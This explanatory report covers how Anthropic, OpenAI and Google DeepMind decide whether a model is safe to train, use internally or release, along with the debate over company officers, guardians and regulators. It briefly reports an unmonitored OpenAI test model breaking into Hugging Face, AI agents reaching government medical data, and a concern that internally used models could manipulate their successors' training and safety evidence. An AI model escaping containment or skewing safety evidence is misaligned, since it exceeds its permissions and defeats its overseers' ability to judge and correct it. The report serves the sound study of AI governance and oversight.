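# How Frontier AI Companies' Own Governance Bodies Decide Whether a Model Is Safe Enough to Train or Release

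## What a company decides when it lets a model be trained further or released

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Three of them, Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (the GPT models) and Google DeepMind (Gemini), publish policies on when a new model is too dangerous to go ahead with. The policies cover large dangers, such as help for someone building a biological weapon, attacks on critical computer systems, or an AI system that acts against the people supposed to control it. Before one of these companies trains a model further, lets its own staff use it or sells access to it, someone has to *certify* the model, which means judging that the safeguards are sufficient and so letting the next step go ahead. At present, most of the people who certify models work for the company or sit on its board.

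### Where a company can stop

A company first trains a model on a very large body of text. It then usually trains the model further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks repeatedly and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. The company next tests the model, then lets its own researchers and engineers use it (internal deployment), and finally releases it to customers (external deployment). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, groups the company's safeguards by similar stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment.

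A model can do harm before it is released, although release gets most of the attention because it puts the model in front of strangers who may want to misuse it. In 2026, while OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, the model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

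Internal use carries its own risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP, 2026) describes AI systems that work throughout an AI developer and so have the opportunity to manipulate both the training of their successors and the evidence about whether those successors are safe. A mistake in approving internal use could therefore make later safety judgments unreliable.

OpenAI paused some of its model training in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the most serious level of hacking ability in its policy. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, while some Astra training continued under those controls. On 18 August, it disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*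 (2026) a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, while staff ran smaller ones to see how the models behaved. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns. By 23 October, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the company was resuming frontier training with stronger defences.

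OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a full, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls that standard an aspiration for now.

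Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which set out the dangers of its models and why it decided to proceed, every three to six months rather than with each new model. If it finds that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway AI research than any it has publicly analysed, it allows itself 30 days to publish an analysis. Staff may therefore have been using a model for weeks before outsiders can read why the company thought that acceptable.

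### What there is to judge

Companies make these decisions under policies called frontier safety frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have followed and trace parts of the AI laws of California, New York and the European Union to these frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features the frameworks share, including tests that do not understate what a model can do, a timetable for running them, some form of oversight, and conditions for halting development. OpenAI has a separate document for its legal obligations, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and uses its older Preparedness Framework to define its own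 practice, including where that goes beyond the law.

Each framework relies on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives someone with only basic technical training meaningful help towards creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. One way for a model to reach Critical in cybersecurity is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have them during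 development, and the framework requires it to halt development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

Each company chooses its own thresholds. Anthropic currently has them for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems (ones that pursue aims their makers did not intend) in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research, but not for cybersecurity. The finding that interrupted work on Astra would therefore not, by itself, have crossed any of Anthropic's thresholds, although the company says it would strongly consider pausing in cases its framework does not cover.

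Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold is harder than the definitions suggest. At OpenAI, staff run automated tests, each with a score set in advance as a warning sign, and put the results into a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee of OpenAI leaders, reads the report and can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper study, such as trials with human experts. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because people keep finding better ways to draw them out. A review can therefore easily end with OpenAI unable to rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, as happened with Astra in early August. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

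Some thresholds are even harder to test. Anthropic regards research as automated if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI's contribution plausibly doubled the pace of progress. Doubling means making two years of ordinary progress in one. If an ordinary year multiplies the effective scale of AI training by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 81. Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July, and acknowledges that the definition has been difficult to put into practice.

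If the model has reached a threshold, or might have, the company must then decide which safeguards the model needs and whether they work. OpenAI's listed safeguards against misuse include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring to catch people who get past the refusals, and limiting access to trusted users. Its safeguards against a misaligned model include human and AI oversight of the model's actions and strict limits on what the model can access. Security controls also matter, because someone who stole the model could remove its protections. Safeguards take time and computing power, and OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the model activity it monitors.

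Finally, the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the frameworks give the least guidance on this decision. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but sets no figure for how unlikely that harm must be. Anthropic asks whether a model's benefits justify its risks.

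Both companies also allow arguments based on *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to what already exists, including the risk from competitors' models. OpenAI may relax its requirements if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must then announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise overall risk, and stay more protective than that developer. Anthropic requires more signatures when a marginal-risk argument plays a major role.

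The consequences of declaring a threshold crossed can affect whether a company declares it. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy implied that it would pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic itself argued against this rule because it gave the company a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, since doing so could trigger very burdensome measures or a pause. They were at first mostly critical of the decision to drop the commitment but later viewed the new policy more favourably, partly because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. OpenAI still has a similar rule for its Critical level, yet it placed Astra there. The incentive therefore does not always prevent a company from declaring a threshold crossed, though one case is little evidence of how often it does.

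### Four powers

Several people and bodies take part in these judgments, and descriptions of them often fail to distinguish four powers. To *advise* is to make a recommendation that someone else may ignore. To *decide* is to give or refuse the approval that the next step requires. To *overrule* is to reverse someone else's decision, and to *replace* is to remove the person who decides and appoint another.

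A model waits until the person who decides approves it, but a body that can only overrule must act to stop a release. Its power is therefore of little use if it learns of the decision late or learns only part of the reasoning. Advisers may not even be able to delay a release. OpenAI's leadership, for example, can decide without the SAG, which the company says has no ability to "filibuster". Replacing a chief executive to stop one release would disrupt everything else the executive does, but the prospect of it may influence decisions that never come to a vote.

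The powers to overrule and replace come largely from company law, and three ideas from it recur in what follows.

A director's *fiduciary duty* is the legal obligation to act with care and loyalty, putting the interests of the company and its shareholders ahead of the director's own. Delaware law governs Anthropic and OpenAI, and Delaware courts seldom second-guess a decision that informed directors made in good faith and with no personal stake.

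A *public benefit corporation* (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Anthropic is a PBC, and so is OpenAI's for-profit company, while Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary corporation. PBC status allows directors to put safety first more than it requires them to, because in Delaware only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue to enforce the balancing requirement.

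A *special class of voting stock* gives its holders more control than their financial stake alone would. The shares may carry extra votes (Alphabet's founders hold shares with ten votes each) or the right to elect particular directors.

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a guardian, a body that can put the company's mission above investors' returns. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which elects a majority of Anthropic's board through special stock and whose members have no financial stake in the company. OpenAI's is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints the for-profit company's directors and whose Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees safety decisions. The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is the Anthropic executive responsible for carrying out its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The table lists boards as able to overrule executives, even where a framework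 only entitles the board to be told of a decision, because company law gives boards authority over executives.

| Company | Body | Who appoints it | Power on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive | Board | Decide, with the RSO |
| Anthropic | RSO | Company management | Decide, with the chief executive |
| Anthropic | Board | LTBT (majority), other shareholders | Overrule, replace; decide if marginal risk is a major argument |
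| Anthropic | LTBT | Existing trustees | Replace, through the board; decide if marginal risk is a major argument |
| OpenAI | SAG | Chief executive or delegate | Advise |
| OpenAI | Chief executive or delegate | Board | Decide |
| OpenAI | SSC | Foundation's board | Overrule |
| OpenAI | Board of the for-profit company | OpenAI Foundation | Overrule, replace |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | Its own directors | Replace, through the board |
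| Google DeepMind | Responsibility and Safety Council | Company management | Decide |
| Google DeepMind | AGI Safety Council | Company management | Advise, in some cases decide |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's board | Alphabet's shareholders | Overrule, replace |

### The two-week case

To compare these arrangements, suppose a company has nearly finished training a new model. In trials, people with little laboratory experience plan dangerous biological work noticeably better with the model than without it, but they still make mistakes that would probably cause them to fail. The experts disagree about whether better prompting would remove those mistakes. The company therefore cannot rule out from these tests that the model has crossed a threshold.

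The safeguards are half finished. A filter that blocks dangerous requests works in the laboratory, but the red team, whose job is to break it, has only just started. Monitoring covers the company's engineers when they use the model, but not yet automated training runs. The safety staff ask for six more weeks. A rival will launch a model of similar ability in two weeks, and the sales staff expect to lose large customers if the company has nothing to show by then.

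The company could halt training, keep the model for internal use, offer it to a few vetted customers, or release it to everyone. Under OpenAI's framework, doubt about the High threshold would delay only the release, while doubt about the Critical threshold would delay training too. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards in response to the rival only after confirming that the rival had released a dangerous system without comparable protection, so the rival's launch date alone would not be enough. Under Anthropic's framework, the chief executive and the RSO could approve the plan by themselves unless the comparison with the rival played a major role in their case for it. If it did, the board and the LTBT would also have to approve the plan.

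The four powers differ in how much time there is to use them. The chief executive can dismiss the safety staff's advice in an afternoon. A committee with the power to overrule the decision has fourteen days, including the time it takes to hear of the decision and read the test results. A board that preferred to replace the chief executive would have to agree to do so, and choose a successor, within the same fourteen days.

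## Three views on who should make that decision

In the two-week case, the safety staff want six more weeks and the sales staff want to match a rival's launch, so someone must make the final decision. One view is that the company's executives should decide, under a published company policy. Another is that a body of guardians with no obligations to investors should decide, or executives who work under such a body. Critics of both views hold that no company should certify its own models, however it decides internally.

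### Company officers under a published policy

The practical case for leaving the decision with executives, as OpenAI and Anthropic usually do, is that the people who built a model usually know more about it than anyone else. They ran the tests, know which results they distrust, and can recheck them the same day. They can also act on a warning before a board could meet. The published policy is meant to keep executives honest by letting outsiders compare what they did with what the company had said it would do.

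Anthropic made a further argument when it rewrote its RSP in February 2026. As Williams and Freund explain it, catastrophic risk depends on what every frontier developer does, so one developer's restraint does not make the world safe. If a company stops to build better safeguards while its rivals carry on, it will fall behind. Another developer, which may take less care, will then build the dangerous capability anyway, and the company that stopped will have lost what the policy calls its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit". On this reasoning, pausing alone could make matters worse.

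Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, defended it in a blog post. According to Williams and Freund, he argued that Anthropic's existing security protections had taken great effort to put in place, and that some higher standards, such as Security Level 5 on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND, cannot currently be met. A company that promised to stop until it met such a standard might be promising to stop indefinitely. Karnofsky also wrote that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely", so Anthropic could not count on a law to hold back every developer at once.

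Williams and Freund accept Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, but only after comparing it with the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind. It could also have formally kept the promise but relied on an exception in the old policy for cases where a rival went ahead without equivalent safeguards. That would have given it a reason to argue that its own model added little risk even when the model added a lot. The third option was to drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about its risks. They prefer this option because it is at least honest about what the company will do.

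The strength of the argument depends on the case. A pause gives away the lead only if a rival is close behind, and it makes the world more dangerous only if that rival is less careful. The argument also assumes that nobody responds to the pause. Williams and Freund think people might, because a real pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the risk seriously and could have pushed others to act. They do not expect the same reaction to a Risk Report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies releasing the model. Every developer can also make this argument about every other developer, and if they all do, none of them will pause.

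Some critics dispute that Anthropic is the more careful company. On 18 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". They include Nate Soares, who runs a research institute that has long warned of extinction from AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who has campaigned for faster development. The statement attacks Anthropic's conduct but doesn't propose anyone else to certify models, so it is not evidence that the signatories want governments to do it. It does bear on the argument about rivals, because if Anthropic is no safer than its competitors, the world loses little when it falls behind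 them.

Defenders of company policies also point out that the policies have become models for law. A company learns by trial which tests and reports are workable, and legislators can then require them of every company. California, for instance, now requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, which appear to cover much the same topics as Anthropic's Risk Reports, according to Williams and Freund. The law can also penalise a company for breaking its own published rules.

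That last feature gives a company a reason to publish weaker rules. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that tracks whether OpenAI keeps its commitments to state officials about its nonprofit, compared the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote for regulators, with the company's older Preparedness Framework. The newer document does not require development to stop when a model reaches the Critical level. Under it, OpenAI "may" seek outside input on its tests, whereas the Preparedness Framework provides for outsiders to run evaluations and try to break the safeguards. The newer document also applies mostly to models released outside the company. Anthropic, too, has a separate document for its legal duties. The rules that become law may therefore be narrower than the practices that made the companies' policies look like a good model.

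The company that writes the policy also chooses which dangers it covers. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at an independent research group, objects that Anthropic has focused from the start on possible future catastrophes and neglected the harm that current systems cause. A company could follow its policy fully without addressing this objection.

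### Guardians who owe investors nothing

Officers who apply their own company's policy can also rewrite it, and they answer to a board that investors would ordinarily elect. So advocates of guardians want the governance structure to include someone investors did not choose.

In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published in October 2023, Morley, Berger and Simmerman explain the thinking behind Anthropic's version. They designed and drafted the LTBT as the company's outside counsel, so they are not neutral. By their account, Anthropic's founders believed that AI might soon become immensely powerful, and saw that the laws and norms that constrain other powerful technologies did not yet apply to the companies developing it. The founders therefore looked for a constraint inside the company. Organising Anthropic as a PBC allowed its directors to weigh the mission against profit. But ordinary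 shareholders would still have elected those directors, so the founders gave the power to choose a majority of the board to the LTBT, whose trustees pick their own successors.

Anthropic's founders believed that the company could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales, so they did not see the arrangement as setting safety against profit. The trustees must therefore pursue the mission together with profit and the interests of the people the company affects. They own no shares, but nothing requires them to disregard shareholders. Morley and colleagues describe the arrangement as "a kind of modest experiment".

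OpenAI's arrangement is stricter on paper. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the company to restructure in 2025, they required its directors to consider only the mission when making safety and security decisions. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as a person, benefits all of humanity. Not For Private Gain regards the restructuring as a major loss for the public, but considers this rule the most important of the twenty concessions the officials secured, partly because it bars directors from counting shareholders' gain at all. If directors could balance the mission against profit, they could always reason that this quarter's revenue will pay for next year's safety research.

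In the two-week case, directors would no longer consider the loss to shareholders if large customers left, but they would still consider the rival. A director could sincerely believe that humanity does better if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful companies, and could vote to release the model for that reason. The rule keeps investors' interests out of the decision, but it doesn't answer Anthropic's argument about pausing alone.

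The usual criticism of guardians is that they will do too little. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, summarise this criticism before adding their own objection. A company needs money from investors, help from large partners, the goodwill of its founder and the loyalty of employees who hold shares, and all of them can press the guardians to give way. Paying guardians for success can't offset this pressure, because a goal such as benefiting humanity is too open-ended to attach a reward to. One proposed remedy is to do more to shield guardians from the profit motive and the ordinary company hierarchy. A Lawfare commentary urged companies to do this shortly after California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill to regulate frontier AI, arguing that they should learn from the failure of OpenAI's nonprofit board.

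Fried and Reiter, who work at Harvard Law School, see a danger in that remedy. They call guardians "agents without principals" because guardians act for humanity, but humanity cannot instruct or dismiss them. Drawing mainly on evidence from an ice cream company, they argue that if investors cannot dismiss guardians either, the guardians may do too much. The result may be what they call "double trouble", in which guardians cost investors a great deal of money and also bring about the opposite of what the guardians wanted.

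### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

Ben & Jerry's was known for progressive politics as well as ice cream. By 1999 its shares had fallen nearly 50% from their peak, and in 2000 Unilever, a large consumer goods company, bought it. To win the deal, Unilever accepted an unusual board, on which it filled two of the eleven seats. The other nine directors elected their own successors, and Unilever could remove one of them only if a majority of the nine asked it to. The board had primary responsibility for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, and it could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive, to whom the staff ultimately reported.

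For two decades the two sides settled their disagreements in private, and the independent directors sometimes got their way. By the board's account, Unilever dropped a plan in 2008 to close a Vermont factory after the directors objected that this would devastate the local economy.

The dispute that ended this concerned Israel. Avi Zinger, a local licensee, had made and sold the ice cream there since the late 1980s, including in territories beyond Israel's 1967 borders. In July 2020 the board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements. Zinger could not easily comply, because Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers because of their location. On 19 July 2021, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, a Unilever appointee, had a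 line added saying that the brand would stay in Israel through a different arrangement. The independent directors had not agreed to that line and disowned it in a statement to NBC.

The reaction fell mostly on Unilever. More than thirty American states had laws against doing business with, or investing in, companies that boycott Israel, and at least six told their pension funds to sell their Unilever holdings. New York's fund alone held $111 million of Unilever stock. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value very quickly. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the fall over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion. An activist investor joined the board in July 2022, and Unilever's chief executive announced his retirement that September.

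By then the directors had lost on the substance as well. Zinger had sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by transferring to him everything he needed to run the business in Israel and the territories, including the Hebrew trademarks and the right to register Arabic ones. Six months before his licence was due to end, he became an owner who could sell the ice cream indefinitely. The directors sued Unilever the next month. Unilever settled by promising charitable payments and purchases from Palestinian almond growers, and in November 2024 the directors sued again over whether it had kept those promises.

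In 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, which amended the Ben & Jerry's bylaws. A retroactive nine-year limit on service made Mittal and two colleagues ineligible. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the two directors the parent company had appointed. The former directors are challenging the changes in court.

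Fried and Reiter's evidence that the guardians defeated their own purpose is stronger than their evidence of what the guardians cost investors. The announcement led to Zinger's lawsuit, which led to the permanent transfer. The financial damage may have had other causes. Unilever published disappointing results at about the time of the announcement, and a press report that Fried and Reiter cite attributes the fall in its shares to rising commodity prices. The headline they cite for the chief executive's departure mentions a "GSK debacle", a failed attempt to buy part of a drug company. Fried also discloses having given expert evidence in a private arbitration linked to one of the disputes the paper covers.

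The same events can be read instead as a case for giving guardians more power over the people who run the company. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024) blames a parent company that nobody could check. The directors could object to how others used the brand, but they did not control the chief executive, the website, the budget or the sale of a foreign business. Fried and Reiter themselves suggest, in a footnote, that the directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power. On this reading, letting investors dismiss the guardians would make the problem worse.

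One case is not enough to decide between these readings, but in both, the guardians forbade something and the people who controlled the assets found another way to do it. Fried and Reiter see a similar sequence at OpenAI in November 2023, when the nonprofit's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reversed themselves within days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft.

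Both acts were drastic. The Ben & Jerry's directors lost when they tried to end a foreign business, but they had apparently saved a factory without a public fight. Holding back one model for six weeks is closer in scale to saving the factory, and it gives investors and staff less reason to work around the guardians. The two failures Fried and Reiter discuss are therefore better evidence about the power to replace a chief executive than about the power to delay a release.

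The Hershey Trust controls the chocolate maker Hershey, and a foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk. Neither of these older companies has had comparable trouble. Fried and Reiter argue that their owners seldom have a reason to fight investors because they need profits to carry out their purposes, mainly a school for the Hershey Trust and medical research for the foundation. By their count, only Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic have combined outside investors with guardians whose mission can conflict sharply with profit. Gioino adds that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who left OpenAI to found their own AI companies, did not adopt the structure.

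### A trust that investors can end

Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's arrangement to the others. A large enough supermajority of its stockholders can amend the LTBT without the trustees' consent, and so can presumably dismiss the trustees and the directors they elected. Morley and colleagues call this power a "failsafe", and Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch". Anthropic has not published how large the supermajority must be, though its lawyers say the requirement rises over time.

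The switch is supposed to work without being used, because trustees who know that investors can remove them will avoid acts that most investors would strongly oppose. As Fried told Gioino, guardians can push the company in a certain direction, "but they can't go too far". Fried and Reiter expect investors to use the switch only when they think the guardians are unreasonable and dismissing them would not look improper to the public. If humanity were really at risk, they expect that most investors would not want to use it, and that the rest would be deterred by fear of public criticism or government intervention.

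However, investors decide what is unreasonable. In the two-week case, the experts disagree about how dangerous the model is, so trustees who backed a six-week delay would look prudent to the safety staff but reckless to a shareholder watching customers leave. Trustees who expected to lose their positions for backing the delay might give way before anyone outside knew they had considered objecting. A trust that exists only as long as a supermajority of investors tolerates it cannot restrain that supermajority. Gioino suggests that the switch may make the Trust irrelevant under real pressure, and a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, describes Anthropic's governance as weak, opaque and open to investors' influence.

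Fried and Reiter concede that the switch weakens the trustees' ability to protect society and makes them more likely to do too little. They also say they do not know whether society is better off with guardians at OpenAI whom investors cannot remove. Their preference for the switch is mainly advice to people buying shares, and someone worried about dangerous models could accept every fact in their paper and still want guardians without a switch.

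Anthropic's founders might be able to stop other investors from using the switch. Fried and Reiter estimate that each of the seven founders held slightly less than 2% of the company in early 2026, or just under 14% together. If votes followed shares, the founders could block a supermajority on their own only if it required more than about 86% of the vote. New share sales reduce their stake further, and by late November *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) was describing Anthropic as a public company worth $1 trillion. A public listing brings in more owners who are interested only in the return, although a supermajority may also be harder to assemble when shareholders are many and scattered.

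Another objection, which applies with or without a switch, is that humanity did not choose the trustees and nonprofit directors who may speak for it. After OpenAI's crisis in 2023, IAI's *We need to democratize AI* called it alarming that a powerful company, and everyone its products affect, should depend on four directors who had barely explained themselves. The essay also criticized state regulators as sluggish and called for a form of company governance with a better claim to represent the public.

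### No company should certify its own models

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, had as much formal power as guardians at any AI company have had. In a May 2024 article for *The Economist*, which Business Insider reported, they stood by the dismissal but concluded that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves and that governments must regulate them. Their experience left them doubtful that any internal body could withstand financial pressure. Fried and Reiter draw a different lesson from the same episode, that the directors were not accountable enough to investors.

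Toner (2024), in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, gave the reasoning to a Senate subcommittee that September. Toner said that there were no agreed scientific methods for measuring how dangerous a model was, and that methods for managing the danger were just as immature. Companies also faced enormous pressure to beat competitors, raise money and attract scarce staff. Even a company trying to do the right thing therefore had a strong reason to hurry and no clear standard for when to wait. At some companies, according to Toner, staff did only the safety work they could fit in before a set launch date, when the launch should have depended on meeting a safety standard. Toner said that serving on OpenAI's board had shown "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line".

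Toner proposed fairly light remedies, which would leave the final decision with the company. Developers would have to disclose their safety tests, internal deployments and incidents. A federal authority could license independent auditors, who would see confidential material without making it public. Employees who raised concerns would have legal protection. OODA Loop's *Former OpenAI board member calls for audits of top AI companies* reports a talk in which Toner said auditors would ensure that companies "aren't just grading their own homework". The Decoder's *AGI system could be built in as little as three years* reports that Toner objected to companies making the detailed decisions about safety entirely by themselves.

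In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) goes further and wants governments to decide. Jackson was writing in September 2026, just after OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it did poorly in safety tests. Jackson thought OpenAI deserved credit for making the right decision, but found it "incredibly worrying that OpenAI is the one making this call at all". The company had repeatedly failed to contain its models, and it had apparently waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its AI agents had reached government medical data. Users were already promising to switch to Anthropic because of the delay. Even if OpenAI kept behaving well, companies further behind had every reason to ignore safety concerns and catch up.

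Jackson and Anthropic agree about the competition, but Anthropic concludes from it that no company should bind itself alone, while Jackson thinks somebody must bind them all. These positions are compatible, since a company can refuse to pause alone and still ask for a law that would make everyone pause. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's reasoning requires it to ask for such a law, and that its efforts to win stronger rules have lagged behind what that reasoning suggests. Who should decide until such a law exists remains in dispute.

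Toner's testimony exposes a weakness in the case for outside certification, which is that a regulator cannot reliably measure the danger if nobody can. An official deciding the two-week case would find the same experts disagreeing about the same tests, and would know the model less well than its makers do. But the official would lose no sales by waiting and could ask the rival the same questions. Anthropic argued in early 2026 that broader outside review was not yet feasible because no well-established organisations existed to do it. Williams and Freund answer that a commitment to work with such organisations would help create them. Toner answers the general complaint that regulation is premature by saying that the same companies keep building more capable systems without waiting for the science.

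A national regulator also cannot reach foreign developers. In 2024 Toner thought that Chinese companies were far from overtaking American ones and that well-designed rules need not slow American companies down. Two years later, Fried and Reiter listed the Chinese company DeepSeek among competitors that were catching up with OpenAI or might have passed it. The closer foreign rivals get, the more Anthropic's argument about a company pausing alone also applies to a country.

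Some developers object to self-certification for other reasons. Mistral, a French company that lets customers download and modify its models, criticised "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else" in a statement to Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). It wants the businesses that use a model to build in the controls they need. That suits how Mistral sells its models, but it leaves the most important decision with the company, which must still choose whether to publish a model and cannot recall the copies afterwards.

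### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement turns on six questions about how these companies actually work.

Who has the formal power to refuse, and does that power cover training and internal use as well as release?

A body may also lose its power by using it, as happened to the Ben & Jerry's directors and to most of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman. If that is the usual result, guardians offer much less protection than their legal documents suggest. But there is still a case for guardians, despite those two failures, if smaller refusals pass without retaliation.

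A company's record of holding back valuable models, at a real loss to itself, also gives some reason to leave the decision with it, particularly if its officers acted without outside pressure. It matters who made each decision, because a chief executive's choice to delay a model shows little about whether a committee could have forced the delay.

The best argument for letting officers decide is that they know more, and guardians depend on those same officers for much of their information. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether, before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company had told its SSC about earlier failures to contain them. It also found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone specifically to help it oversee the company.

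Every candidate's financial interests, or lack of them, can affect the decision. Executives and staff may hold shares, and directors may run businesses that buy from the company. Trustees without a stake avoid that conflict, but Fried and Reiter's point about incentives still applies to them, because having nothing to gain from a release does not give them a strong reason to oppose it.

Leaving the decision with company officers is less dangerous if outsiders can see the evidence, talk to the staff and publish what they find. Without that access, outsiders can judge whether the company followed its policy only from what it chooses to disclose about its conduct.

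## Who can say no at Anthropic

At Anthropic, different documents govern who approves models and who chooses directors. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which the board can rewrite, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) normally decide whether to approve a model. The certificate of incorporation and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) agreement determine who chooses directors, and changing those documents takes more than a board vote.

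### The procedure under version 2

Anthropic followed version 2 of the RSP from October 2024 to February 2026. Staff carried out a full assessment when a model's effective computing power had grown fourfold since the last assessment, or after six months of accumulated improvements. They then wrote a Capability Report, in which they had to make a positive case that the model was well short of each capability threshold. If they could not, Anthropic had to bring in stronger safeguards, and staff wrote a Safeguards Report to show that these met the required standard.

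Both reports went to the chief executive and the RSO, who decided whether the evidence was good enough and whether to deploy the model. If they chose to go ahead, they had to send their decision and the report behind it to the board and the LTBT before acting, but they didn't need either body's approval. Directors and trustees could object beforehand, but only the board could make an objection binding.

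Under the first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic set its tests in advance and the board approved them. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company dropped this because its most accurate tests changed too often for prior approval to be practical.

Besides approving models, the RSO makes sure that work under the policy has enough resources, proposes changes to the policy, checks major contracts against it, handles reports of violations, and interprets unclear wording. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish held the post until October 2024, when the company gave it to another co-founder, chief science officer Jared Kaplan.

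The policy calls for approval from both executives, so either should be able to hold up a model by refusing, but it has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them. It also gives the RSO no fixed term and no special protection from dismissal, so an RSO who refused would need either the chief executive's tolerance or the board's support.

Version 2 limited the two executives' judgment by keeping what Anthropic described as its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". If the safeguards were not ready, the executives could not approve the model without breaking the policy or getting the board to change it.

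That made it very important to determine whether a model had crossed a threshold. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced version 2.

### What the February 2026 rewrite changed

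Anthropic replaced its implied promise to pause with a published table that lists, for each capability threshold, what the company plans to do and what it thinks every frontier developer should do. It uses the recommendations for all developers to guide its planning and lobbying, but states that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's own plans for the most dangerous biological models fall well short of what it recommends for developers. One threshold covers a model that could replace the scarce experts, perhaps a few hundred people worldwide, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic recommends that a developer with such a model make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not misuse or steal it, which would probably require Level 4 on RAND's security scale. Anthropic itself plans to extend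 its existing protections to more kinds of use, study the most likely routes to such a weapon, and share its findings with policymakers. Under version 2 of its policy, a model past a threshold had to wait for the required safeguards, but under the new policy Anthropic can go ahead without meeting its own recommendation.

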